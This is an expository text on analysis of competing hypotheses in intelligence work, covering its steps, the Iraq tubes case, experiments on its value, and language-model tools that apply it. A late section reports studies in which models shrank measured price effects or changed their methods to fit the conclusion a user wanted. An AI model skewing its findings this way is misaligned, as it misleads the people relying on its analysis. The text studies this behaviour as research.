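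## Analysis of competing hypotheses and whether it works

An analyst who knows where her evidence came from and who selected it still has to decide which explanation it supports. American and British agencies teach a procedure for this called analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from settling on a favorite explanation too early. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), ACH spread after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, when Congress required American agencies to use structured techniques like it. The agencies adopted ACH before anyone had tested it thoroughly, and most experiments since then have found little or no benefit.

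### The eight steps

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence work, Heuer describes how most analysts reason. They pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and look no further if it does. Much of the same evidence may support other answers equally well, but they never find out. ACH makes them compare all the answers at once:

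1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and nobody can choose an answer that is not on the list.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
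4. Reword, merge or add hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The most likely one is usually the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Find the few items that decide the result, and ask what would change if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, because a decision maker may need a plan for the less likely ones.
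8. Name future events that would suggest the judgment is wrong. Doing this in advance makes it harder to explain them away later.

Heuer considers step 3 perhaps the most important. He gives the example of a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Evidence that fits every hypothesis likewise doesn't help an analyst choose between them. Analysts who fill in a matrix often discover that their judgment depends on two or three pieces of evidence rather than the large body of it they thought they were using.

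Step 5 borrows an idea from the philosophy of science. Evidence that supports one hypothesis, however much there is, may also support a rival, whereas one clear contradiction can be enough to reject a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues object that this works for universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. Analysts mostly deal with questions about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one report can rarely settle those.

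Heuer also warns against dropping a hypothesis because nothing supports it yet. An analyst should keep an unproven hypothesis until there is evidence against it. According to *Case Study*, American analysts made this mistake in November 1990. They judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

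Heuer calls the count of contradictions only a rough ranking and insists that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide. In later, more mechanical versions of ACH, analysts score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative scores.

### A matrix for the aluminum tubes

Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium needed for a bomb. They called Iraq's attempts to buy them "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The agencies had predicted in 1994 that Iraq would most likely choose centrifuges if it restarted the program, so the tubes fit what they already expected.

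The rival explanation was that the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets. The table shows one reasonable way to mark the main evidence in *Case Study* against each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Tubes are for centrifuges | Tubes are for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes could be used in centrifuges | Consistent | Consistent |
| They have the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq declared to inspectors in 1996 | Inconsistent | Consistent |
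| Iraq says they are for rockets | Consistent | Consistent |
| Iraq hid much of its nuclear program before 1991 | Consistent | Consistent |

Only the match with the declared rockets separates the hypotheses, and it counts against the centrifuge hypothesis. The analysts relied mainly on two other rows, that the tubes could work in centrifuges and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear program. By asking whether the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, they effectively set aside the evidence that the tubes were better suited to rockets. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for 81-millimeter rockets and that its uranium enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991.

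A matrix might have helped here, because step 3 requires an analyst to check how well each fact fits the rocket explanation too. But Iraq's account of the tubes shows how easily the procedure can fail. Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not they were, so its statement should have carried almost no weight. The agencies instead called it a "cover story" meant to conceal the nuclear program, treating the denial as evidence for the accusation. According to *Case Study*, they had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

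An analyst can extend the cover story to any awkward fact. If the tubes match Iraq's rockets, perhaps Iraq ordered them in that size to make the story believable. Once she accepts this, she can change the only "inconsistent" in the table to "consistent", which ties the two hypotheses. ACH favors the hypothesis with the fewest contradictions, so it rewards one flexible enough to explain anything.

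Bayes' rule limits how far an analyst can use deception to explain away contrary evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Iraq would disguise an order for centrifuge tubes as rocket parts, and a 1 percent chance that an undisguised order for centrifuge tubes would match the rockets anyway. If the tubes are for centrifuges, the probability of a match is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11. If they are for rockets, it might be 0.8, since Iraq could have changed the rocket design. The likelihood ratio is then about 7 in favor of rockets. An analyst who had been 80 percent sure of centrifuges should drop to about 35 percent, even after allowing for disguise.

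### Where counting departs from Bayes' rule

ACH can also go wrong when nobody is making excuses for a theory. On the export question, suppose three independent pieces of evidence each have a probability of 0.9 if restrictions are coming and 0.3 if they are not. None of them would be very surprising in either case, so an analyst can reasonably mark all three as consistent with both hypotheses. Neither hypothesis then has any evidence counted against it, and under step 4 she would delete the three rows because they don't appear to distinguish between the hypotheses.

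But each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, so together they favor restrictions by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, which raises the probability from 20 percent to 87. The first row of the table on the tubes has the same defect on a smaller scale. Some rocket tubes probably wouldn't work in a centrifuge, so the fact that these could is weak evidence for centrifuges, and marking it "consistent" in both columns leaves that out.

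Ignoring the positive scores can even lead ACH to favor the less likely hypothesis. Suppose there are four pieces of evidence like those three, and a fifth with a probability of 0.05 if restrictions are coming and 0.2 if they are not. The analyst scores the fifth −2 under restrictions and −1 under no restrictions, so ACH favors no restrictions. By Bayes' rule, the first four items favor restrictions by 81 to 1, and the fifth reduces this to about 20 to 1.

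The scores also depend on what each analyst means by them. In an example adapted from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items are mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A and that three items are more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. They differ only in how readily they score an item −2 instead of −1. All three score the items against A at −1 each, for a total of −5. The first analyst scores all three items against B at −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. The second uses −2 for two of them, which gives B −5 and produces a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, gives B −3 and prefers B.

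ACH also has no fixed place for how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived. An analyst can add this as a row, but a single row counts the same whether the hypothesis started at 30 percent or 1 percent.

Heuer offered a way out of most of these problems as an optional refinement to step 3. He says an analyst may replace the symbols with the probability of seeing each piece of evidence if the hypothesis were true. To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst then only has to multiply these probabilities down each column and by the starting probability. Britain's defense ministry asks its analysts a similar question in its handbook, but has them score the answers from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. A hypothesis can then lose only four points from evidence that nearly rules it out, and one favorable item can make up for that.

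### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

ACH's main purpose is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or to give it too much weight. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested whether it does in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004). Their 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. The participants had to explain the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, which might have been caused by a loading error, static electricity or a device planted by a crew member. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favored the loading error and the device, and the later ones contained evidence against them.

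Cheikes and colleagues measured bias by the correlation between how strongly people believed a hypothesis after one round and how much they thought the next round supported it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people with no experience as analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without, so ACH seemed to help them a great deal. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, which could also be chance. Each of these subgroups had only five to seven people.

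ACH had one other benefit. When people without ACH misread a neutral item, they usually took it as support for a hypothesis, while ACH users took it as support or as evidence against about equally often. But after all four rounds, both groups still gave the loading error the highest average probability. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published the same experiment in a journal under the same title, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

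In 2019 Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the American intelligence on Iraq. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people received information. The experiment was small, with only about a 45 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a real benefit. In her 2020 book, *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Whitesmith proposes a different approach.

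Analysts may also be less biased than Heuer assumed. Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets matrices that were already filled in. Judging by the hypotheses they chose, 66 percent seemed to weigh evidence on both sides, 19 percent to rely only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent to rely only on contradictions, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98 percent of those who weighed both sides changed their answer appropriately, compared with only a third of those who relied on contradictions.

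This is a fairly easy test of bias, because somebody had already marked the contradictions. The analysts also had no favorite theory to protect, unlike the experts on Iraq, who had believed theirs for years. But the result undermines the rule that analysts should count only evidence against a hypothesis.

In another experiment, Dhami and colleagues gave 161 university students and staff the same information in different layouts. People were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of Heuer's matrix. Reading along a row may make it easier to take in everything about one hypothesis. Nobody seems to have repeated the result yet, but swapping a table's rows and columns is easy.

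### Does it make judgments more accurate?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports on an early test in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal methods. Cheikes and colleagues describe his results as mixed, because ACH helped analysts solve only one of his two problems.

Mandel and colleagues ran a more careful test with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, first received half a day of training in ACH and had to use it. The analysts then had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics (such as being employed or speaking a certain language) were in each tribe, and which of these the man had. If the characteristics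 are independent, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities: 46 percent for Conda, 31 for Dengo, 15 for Bango and 8 for Acanda.

The probabilities given by analysts who used ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for analysts who didn't use it and 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it. The analysts who used ACH were also no better at ranking the tribes.

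The ACH users were, however, much better at recognizing useful evidence. Their ratings of the 12 characteristics correlated at 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But the ACH users with the best ratings were no more accurate than the rest. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH directs attention to each row but offers only a crude rule for combining them, which fits the arithmetic above.

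*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of the same 50 analysts to see what they had actually done.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each item separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
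| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only evidence against each tribe | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training worked for some steps, but most of the ACH group ignored the rule to count only contradictions, and 19 of them added up evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an organization trains analysts in ACH, which is what a manager needs to know, but it is weaker evidence of how well the procedure would work if analysts followed it strictly.

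Neglecting population shares probably made the analysts' judgments less accurate. Without those shares, the 12 characteristics make Acanda slightly more likely than Conda, at 36 percent to 33 percent, although Acanda makes up only a twentieth of the population. ACH doesn't include such starting probabilities, and the analysts who used it mostly forgot them.

Real evidence seldom comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian university graduates, who were not analysts, whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check with a verdict such as "likely", and statements from two informants with Admiralty grades. The participants had already assigned their own probabilities to these words and grades, so the researchers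 could compare their answers with what those probabilities implied.

ACH did not improve performance on any of the measures. Participants who used it were slightly less consistent when they saw the same case again with the roles reversed, although this difference was of borderline statistical significance. They also gave weight to worthless evidence. A statement they considered equally likely to be true or false still affected their scores about 32 percent as much as one they considered certain. These participants had read only one slide about ACH and some instructions, so trained analysts might do better.

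In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), Wilcox and Mandel examine six experiments and conclude that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. They advise agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel helped run three of the experiments described in this section, so the findings are less independent than the number of papers suggests. But Whitesmith reached similar conclusions without him, as did Cheikes and colleagues, who thought ACH promising enough to recommend further work on it.

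### What its defenders reply

Supporters of ACH say that even if it doesn't improve judgments, it leaves an audit trail, a written account of how the analyst reached a conclusion. Heuer thought a matrix would let colleagues find the exact point on which they disagreed. The 50 analysts' papers partly support the claim about an audit trail. Dhami and colleagues could compare the final conclusion with the working for all 25 ACH users, but for only 16 of the 25 other analysts, because the rest had not left enough to check.

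But the trail was often misleading. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, while all 16 of the others were consistent. Only one ACH user applied the scoring scale consistently from row to row. A supervisor who read only the matrix would therefore often have misunderstood why the analyst reached her conclusion, but could at least have seen that something was wrong and asked.

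Another defense of ACH is that it works best in teams, where people with different knowledge can fill in different parts of the matrix. This is plausible, particularly for step 1, but has little evidence behind it. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment by Convertino and colleagues in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in those whose members began with similar beliefs. Since every group used ACH, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it. It does suggest that choosing team members who disagree matters more than having them use a matrix.

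The most common objection is that laboratory tasks are unlike real work, where evidence is ambiguous, sources lie and nobody supplies a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues accept this difference but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. Their reply is only partly convincing, because Heuer designed ACH for people with too much evidence to remember and a theory they were reluctant to give up. The four-tribes problem involved neither, so ACH could be useless there and still help with longer, messier problems.

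But the objection doesn't explain why ACH did not reliably help in the other studies. The battleship task had 60 pieces of conflicting evidence, Whitesmith based her task on a real intelligence failure, and Karvetski and Mandel used graded informants and vague language.

The defenders have a better case on the steps that researchers have hardly tested. In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, so the results cannot show whether step 1 helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Participants also mostly received all their evidence instead of searching for it. Dhami and colleagues describe one exception, by Maegherman and colleagues, in which 191 law students could choose what further evidence to collect about a suspect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about bias both preferred questions that might clear him. ACH made no difference,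 perhaps because there was little bias to remove.

The extra time ACH takes is a drawback, though Mandel and colleagues report often hearing managers say that ACH at least does no harm. Analysts may also resist using it. Dhami and colleagues mention army intelligence officers who avoided ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

### Correcting and pooling judgments

An agency can adjust analysts' probabilities afterward instead of changing how the analysts think. Mandel and colleagues tried this with the 50 analysts. If someone gave the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, a total of 120, the researchers took 5 points off each so that the four numbers added up to 100. This reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, or by 35 percent. Dividing each number by the total worked slightly better, with an error of 13 points.

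The researchers then averaged the corrected judgments. With all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61 percent below the original. Most of the improvement came from combining the judgments of the first two or three people, so a small office could do this easily.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Averages move toward the middle, and the right answers here were not extreme. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25 percent would have been off by 13.5 points. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have reduced that to 9.5, almost as good as 50 analysts combined. But averaging did improve the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it didn't do for random numbers, so their judgments contained some information.

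Evidence from real forecasts is more encouraging but not conclusive. American agencies have run a classified prediction market, which combines analysts' forecasts and shows them the result. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from ordinary analysis. Mandel (2019), who favors such methods, urged some skepticism about the size of the advantage and about whether combining forecasts had caused it.

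Pooling judgments also works less well after people use ACH. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, collected judgments from the same people before and after they used ACH. Averages of the earlier judgments were more accurate, and the gap grew as more people were included. ACH may have pushed everyone toward the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove.

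A short course in probability may be a better use of training time. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which analysts worked through eight problems, judging the probabilities of two hypotheses in each and then choosing between them. Only 53 percent always chose the hypothesis they had rated as more likely. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83 percent did.

### Evidence that never reaches the matrix

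None of these methods can correct for biased collection. An analyst using ACH can only work with the evidence she has. Suppose that is just the ministry's page about five exporters whose licenses arrived on time. She enters each license as a row, marks all five inconsistent with restrictions, and concludes that restrictions are very unlikely. She has followed the procedure correctly, but the page is almost worthless as evidence because the ministry chose the licenses. If 50 colleagues filled in the same five rows and she averaged their answers, the error would remain and would look like a consensus.

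Copied reports cause a similar problem, because eight articles about one late license can fill eight rows of the matrix. Karvetski and colleagues found that ACH users tended to treat two clues that always occurred together as independent. This tendency was stronger when the overlap was more obvious, perhaps because people copied the same marks into the next row.

A simple improvement is to write each row as a description of how the evidence arrived. The five licenses become a single row, "the ministry published five licenses that arrived on time". The analyst then asks how likely the ministry would be to publish that page if restrictions were coming and if they were not. The two likelihoods are nearly equal, so the row has almost no effect. To write the row this way, she has to know who chose the evidence, which she can't learn from the matrix.

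Heuer tried to account for missing evidence. In step 2, an analyst asks what she should be seeing if each hypothesis were true. If she doesn't see it, she asks whether it hasn't happened, isn't normally visible, is being hidden, or hasn't been looked for. She can then enter its absence in the matrix like any other evidence.

Heuer's example is India's nuclear test in May 1998, which surprised American intelligence agencies. They had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that an analyst using ACH would have included the hypothesis that India was hiding preparations for a test, and would then have asked whether she could expect to see any sign of them.

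The arithmetic supports him. Suppose an analyst gives open preparations for a test a probability of 10 percent, hidden preparations 10 percent, and no test 80 percent. Satellites would detect open preparations 60 percent of the time and hidden ones 10 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the probability of a test falls from 20 percent to 14 percent. If the analyst had forgotten about concealment and treated the whole 20 percent as open preparations, it would have fallen to 9 percent.

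Heuer's claim that ACH would have raised the alarm benefits from hindsight, however, and Iraq shows the opposite danger. American analysts took Iraqi deception very seriously in 2002, which was part of the problem. Counting contradictions is an especially poor way to test a deception hypothesis, because analysts can make almost any evidence fit it, as some did with the defector Nosenko. Its column in the matrix may therefore never receive a minus.

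To prevent this, an analyst can make deception a separate hypothesis, give it a starting probability, and list what it predicts before looking at the evidence. "Centrifuges disguised as a rocket order" would predict purchases of other centrifuge parts and a building to house the machines. If a good search found neither, the hypothesis would become less likely. Heuer also suggests marking how easily someone could have faked each item, and in step 6 asking whether the opponent knew about the source and what he stood to gain. Counterintelligence officers ask the same questions about a source the opponent may control. The answers help the analyst set a starting probability that takes deception into account without assuming it.

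Forgetting to consider deception may be a smaller risk than suspecting it too much. In Whitesmith's experiment, the possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced people's judgments of credibility more than any other factor. Analysts who already think about deception may need more help limiting their suspicion than remembering to consider deception.

None of the experiments tested whether adding a deception hypothesis or a row for missing evidence improves judgments. The analysts judging the captured man were even told that he had taken a truth serum, so they had little reason to consider deception. The case for both additions therefore rests on Bayes' rule and past failures. An analyst also can't fill in a row for missing evidence without knowing how thorough the search was. In 2002, some people counting Iraqi trucks did not know that the satellites were taking more pictures.

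## Having language models test rival explanations

An analyst who scores 60 pieces of evidence against five hypotheses has to make 300 judgments. In the experiments on ACH, people often skipped steps or applied the scoring scale inconsistently. A language model can make all 300 judgments in minutes without fatigue, but it is much less clear that its conclusions are any better than an analyst's.

### How a model fills in the matrix

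Roberts (2025) presented a simple ACH tool in *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk at a security conference. Roberts teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University, and he thinks analysts neglect structured techniques partly because they take too long. His tool calls a language model in three stages. The first lists hypotheses that could answer a question, such as who was behind the XZ backdoor (malicious code hidden in a widely used piece of free software). The second writes evidence for and against each hypothesis, and the third scores that evidence. According to a summary of his blog post of the same name, he used GPT-4 and a scale from −5 to +5. The tool then adds up the scores and ranks the hypotheses by total.

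The tool then exports a spreadsheet for the analyst, who has to check it, add evidence, correct scores she disagrees with, and decide. This leaves her a lot to do, because GPT-4 writes the evidence from memory, with no search step, and some of it may be false. The tool also gathers evidence for one hypothesis at a time, whereas Heuer's procedure compares each item with all the hypotheses. If GPT-4 happens to write more supporting points for one suspect, that suspect gets a higher total.

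Roberts had a different problem with a second tool, which lists the assumptions in a finished report. The report was too long for the model, so he split it into parts. The tool found 30 assumptions of varying quality, but often missed evidence for them elsewhere in the report.

An AI research assistant could avoid some of these problems by working from the pages it has found:

1. Propose hypotheses in several separate runs, merge the duplicates, and let the user add her own.
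2. Extract the evidence and give each independent origin one row, which states how the evidence arrived.
3. Estimate how likely each row would be under every hypothesis. Use a fresh call for each row, and leave out the user's question and the results so far.
4. Combine the estimates with ordinary software.
5. Remove one row at a time, recalculate, and report which changes would alter the ranking.

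*ACH-Grounding (suprathermal, GitHub)* describes an open-source tool that divides the work similarly. The language model fills in the cells, and conventional code ranks the hypotheses. Users can enter hypotheses and evidence they have already verified. The tool works best on small problems because its cost grows with the square of the total number of hypotheses and pieces of evidence. Increasing that total from 20 to 100 would make it about 25 times as expensive.

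Software can easily do step 5, which is tedious by hand. In the export example, suppose the assistant starts with a 20 percent probability that there are restrictions and has four rows of evidence: two exporters with late licenses (a likelihood ratio of 3 each), the ministry's denial (which barely counts against restrictions), and the customs broker's photograph (a ratio of 2).

| Evidence used | Probability of restrictions |
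|---|---|
| All four rows | 81% |
| Without the ministry's denial | 82% |
| Without the photograph | 67% |
| Without one of the exporters | 58% |
| Without both exporters | 31% |

The two exporters' rows together determine which hypothesis ranks first, though no single row does. The user now knows that calling both exporters would be more useful than checking the ministry's website again.

The same calculation can help the assistant decide what to search for next. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) proposes valuing evidence by whether it would change the result, which gives no advantage to evidence that confirms a favored explanation. Suppose imports would fall sharply with probability 0.9 if restrictions were coming and 0.2 if they were not. A sharp fall would raise the estimated probability of restrictions from 81 to 95 percent, while normal imports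 would lower it to 34 percent. The assistant should therefore look up the import figures before it reads a sixth newspaper with the same agency story, because that story would leave the estimate at 81 percent.

Some designs give the user control much earlier. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which nothing the model proposes enters the argument until the user accepts it. The system also stores each piece of evidence separately from the assumption that connects it to a claim, so a user can reject the assumption and keep the evidence. Four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, tried the system, which is too few to show whether such a system improves conclusions.

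### Whether structured techniques help a model

The experiments on human analysts did not test whether structured techniques help people think of better hypotheses. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they help language models do so. The study started from 988 documents by experts, including scientific papers, financial analyses, and reports on accidents and computer failures. AI agents removed the conclusions and left the facts. The models then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating, with supporting evidence or a plan for testing them.

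Fifteen models did this twice, first with a plain prompt and then with a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH and structured brainstorming. They could choose which techniques to use and in what order. Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared two sets of hypotheses at a time without knowing which answer was correct, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. Each model received a rating based on the results, much as chess players do. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did best with the plain prompt, and all three beat the hypotheses taken from the experts' own documents.

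The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Opus 4.6, and averaged almost zero. But averaging each subject's published ratings over the 15 models shows that the effect differed between subjects.

| Subject | Average change with the techniques |
|---|---|
| Biomedical science | −34 |
| Machine learning | −17 |
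| Social science | −25 |
| Financial analysis | +24 |
| Computer failures | +13 |
| Accident investigations | +38 |

Each model could submit only one hypothesis in the scientific subjects but several in the other three. That may be why the techniques helped more in those three, since most of them are meant to make people consider alternatives. Another possible reason is that financial analysis and accident investigation are closer to intelligence work. But the gains are small. The average gain in those three subjects was 25 points, which means winning about 54 percent of comparisons if the ratings work as in chess. Without Kimi K2.5, the average falls to 16 points.

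Zhong and colleagues noticed one way the techniques did harm. Some models developed several good hypotheses but submitted only a few of them. ACH could encourage this because it works by rejecting hypotheses, but the comparison covers the whole library of techniques, so it can't isolate the effect of any one. An assistant could guard against this by having software carry every hypothesis into the final answer unless recorded evidence counts against it.

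The ratings also measure how good a list of hypotheses looks, not whether it includes the true explanation. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as Seed 2.0 Pro did overall, but they agreed with it much less in biomedical science. HypoSpace, a 2025 test summarized by OpenTrain, measured how much models leave out by using problems for which the researchers knew every valid explanation. As the number of possible explanations grew, the ones the models gave usually remained valid, but the models repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the total.

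Training a model to use ACH may work better than just telling it to. *AgentCDM* (2025) describes small models trained to decide between conflicting answers using ACH-style reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, they scored higher than a single model by 22.5 percentage points with Llama 3 and 29.3 with Mistral 7B. They also beat voting and models that had only received ACH instructions.

However, exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model does intelligence work. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*. They describe a test in which GPT-4o answered 91 percent of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 72 percent for human experts. In a separate test modeled on analysts' work, no model described complex attackers acceptably or wrote reports of acceptable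 quality. Palmieri and colleagues also found no standard benchmark for comparing AI systems that do open-source intelligence. Researchers had tested the agents only when nobody was trying to deceive them.

### When the user wants a particular answer

A minister who has announced that restrictions are coming may ask her assistant to show that they are coming. The assistant may build this premise into its queries, as Xiao and Yu found. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether the premise can affect the analysis even when the evidence stays the same.

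Allen and Peterson invented price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. In these records, the mergers gradually raised prices by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and had no effect in three others. Fourteen models received the records and could run code to analyze them. In some runs, the request was neutral ("I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger"). In others, the user wanted to show "that hospitals raise prices post merger" or that they did not. They ran each version 30 times per model, or 15 times for the Gemini models, which cost more. They repeated the experiment with the same data relabeled as sales figures for shops.

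The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic; Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash from Google; and two versions of Grok 4 from xAI. The newest and strongest models were generally the most accurate when given the neutral request, but they were also often the easiest to sway. When the user wanted to show no effect, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all reported much smaller price increases. The models sometimes changed their statistical methods too. A reader who saw only one analysis might find nothing wrong with it, because several methods were defensible.

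One objection is that "show" instructs the models to argue a case. That would excuse a one-sided presentation, but not changing the measurements. A better objection is that the measure may exaggerate the trade-off. Allen and Peterson measured how much a model's estimate shrank under pressure, as a share of its neutral estimate. If a model's estimate goes from 4 percent when asked neutrally to 1 percent under pressure, it has shrunk by three quarters. A weak model that missed the effect when asked neutrally has a small estimate to begin with, so it can look resistant to pressure.

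The result also comes from one kind of task, and all the models tested now have successors. In Xiao and Yu's later experiment, Claude Opus 5 ignored the user's wrong guess while Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, did not, so greater ability doesn't always make a model easier to sway. Developers have to test how each new model behaves under pressure, since they can't infer this from its accuracy on neutral questions.

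Allen and Peterson recommend running the analysis with several framings. On the export question, the assistant could ask whether restrictions are coming, then ask for a case that they are, and then for a case that they are not. If the three runs give estimates of 45, 70 and 20 percent from the same evidence, the user should not rely on any of them. If they give 45, 48 and 43, the wording matters little, although all three could still be wrong.

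Hiding the user's preference takes less work. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a forum post, offers a prompt for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. The prompt presents the work as someone else's, because models often validate work that users call their own. It also has the model keep several hypotheses about the project open and update their probabilities at each step. An assistant could rewrite "show that restrictions are coming" as a neutral question before scoring starts. If the minister still wants a speech arguing that restrictions are coming, the assistant can write it separately and also give her the honest estimate.

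### Scores that depend on wording

Software has an advantage over human analysts when a matrix is large. Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin estimate in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning* that building a matrix from ten news articles takes about 30 to 90 model calls and costs one to three cents with GPT-4o mini. Every call can carry the same instructions, so no row gets less attention because an analyst is tired.

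Identical instructions do not guarantee consistent scores. Zhong and colleagues also had Seed 2.0 Pro, the judge in the direct comparisons, mark each set of hypotheses from 1 to 5. In the scientific subjects, at least 95 percent of the marks were 4 or higher, so they barely separated models that were hundreds of rating points apart. The form of the question also affected the ranking, which counted each model with and without the techniques. The experts' hypotheses came first by these marks but only eighth when the same judge compared the same answers directly.

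This suggests asking for comparisons in an evidence matrix as well. A model that scores a late license separately for each hypothesis may rate it "consistent" with both. The assistant can get a more specific answer by asking under which hypothesis a late license is more likely, and by what factor. That factor is an estimate of the likelihood ratio. The assistant can then reword the evidence, swap the order of the hypotheses and ask again. If the estimates range from 2 to 6, it should carry that range through to the final probability.

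### Several models, or one model several times

Running the same model five times and reporting that all five "reviewers" agreed is a form of circular reporting. Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation. If a model's answers scatter around 60 percent, a hundred runs will average very close to 60. But if the right answer is 30 percent, the average is still wrong by 30 points, and the close agreement makes the wrong answer look precise.

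By the formula for dependent reports, even twenty runs are worth only 1.23 independent opinions if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

Using models from different companies should help, but nobody can assume that they are independent. They learn from much of the same text, and Khan and colleagues found that models from different providers tended to prefer the same sources. Developers can measure the overlap on questions with known answers. Suppose two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 percent of the questions. If both are wrong on 15 percent, the correlation is

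(0.15 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.69

and the two models together are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. It is better to measure this on the kind of question the assistant will face, because two models could fail on different mathematics problems but believe the same propaganda.

Another approach is to have models argue against each other. In one version of the system by Aperstein and colleagues, an advocate for each hypothesis argues from the same articles and cites the three most relevant, and a judge picks the winner. Aperstein and colleagues describe gains, but the results tables in their draft are still empty. The draft's only results come from a pilot on 79 yes-or-no forecasting questions, where GPT-4o mini with simple prompts did no better than always giving the more common answer.

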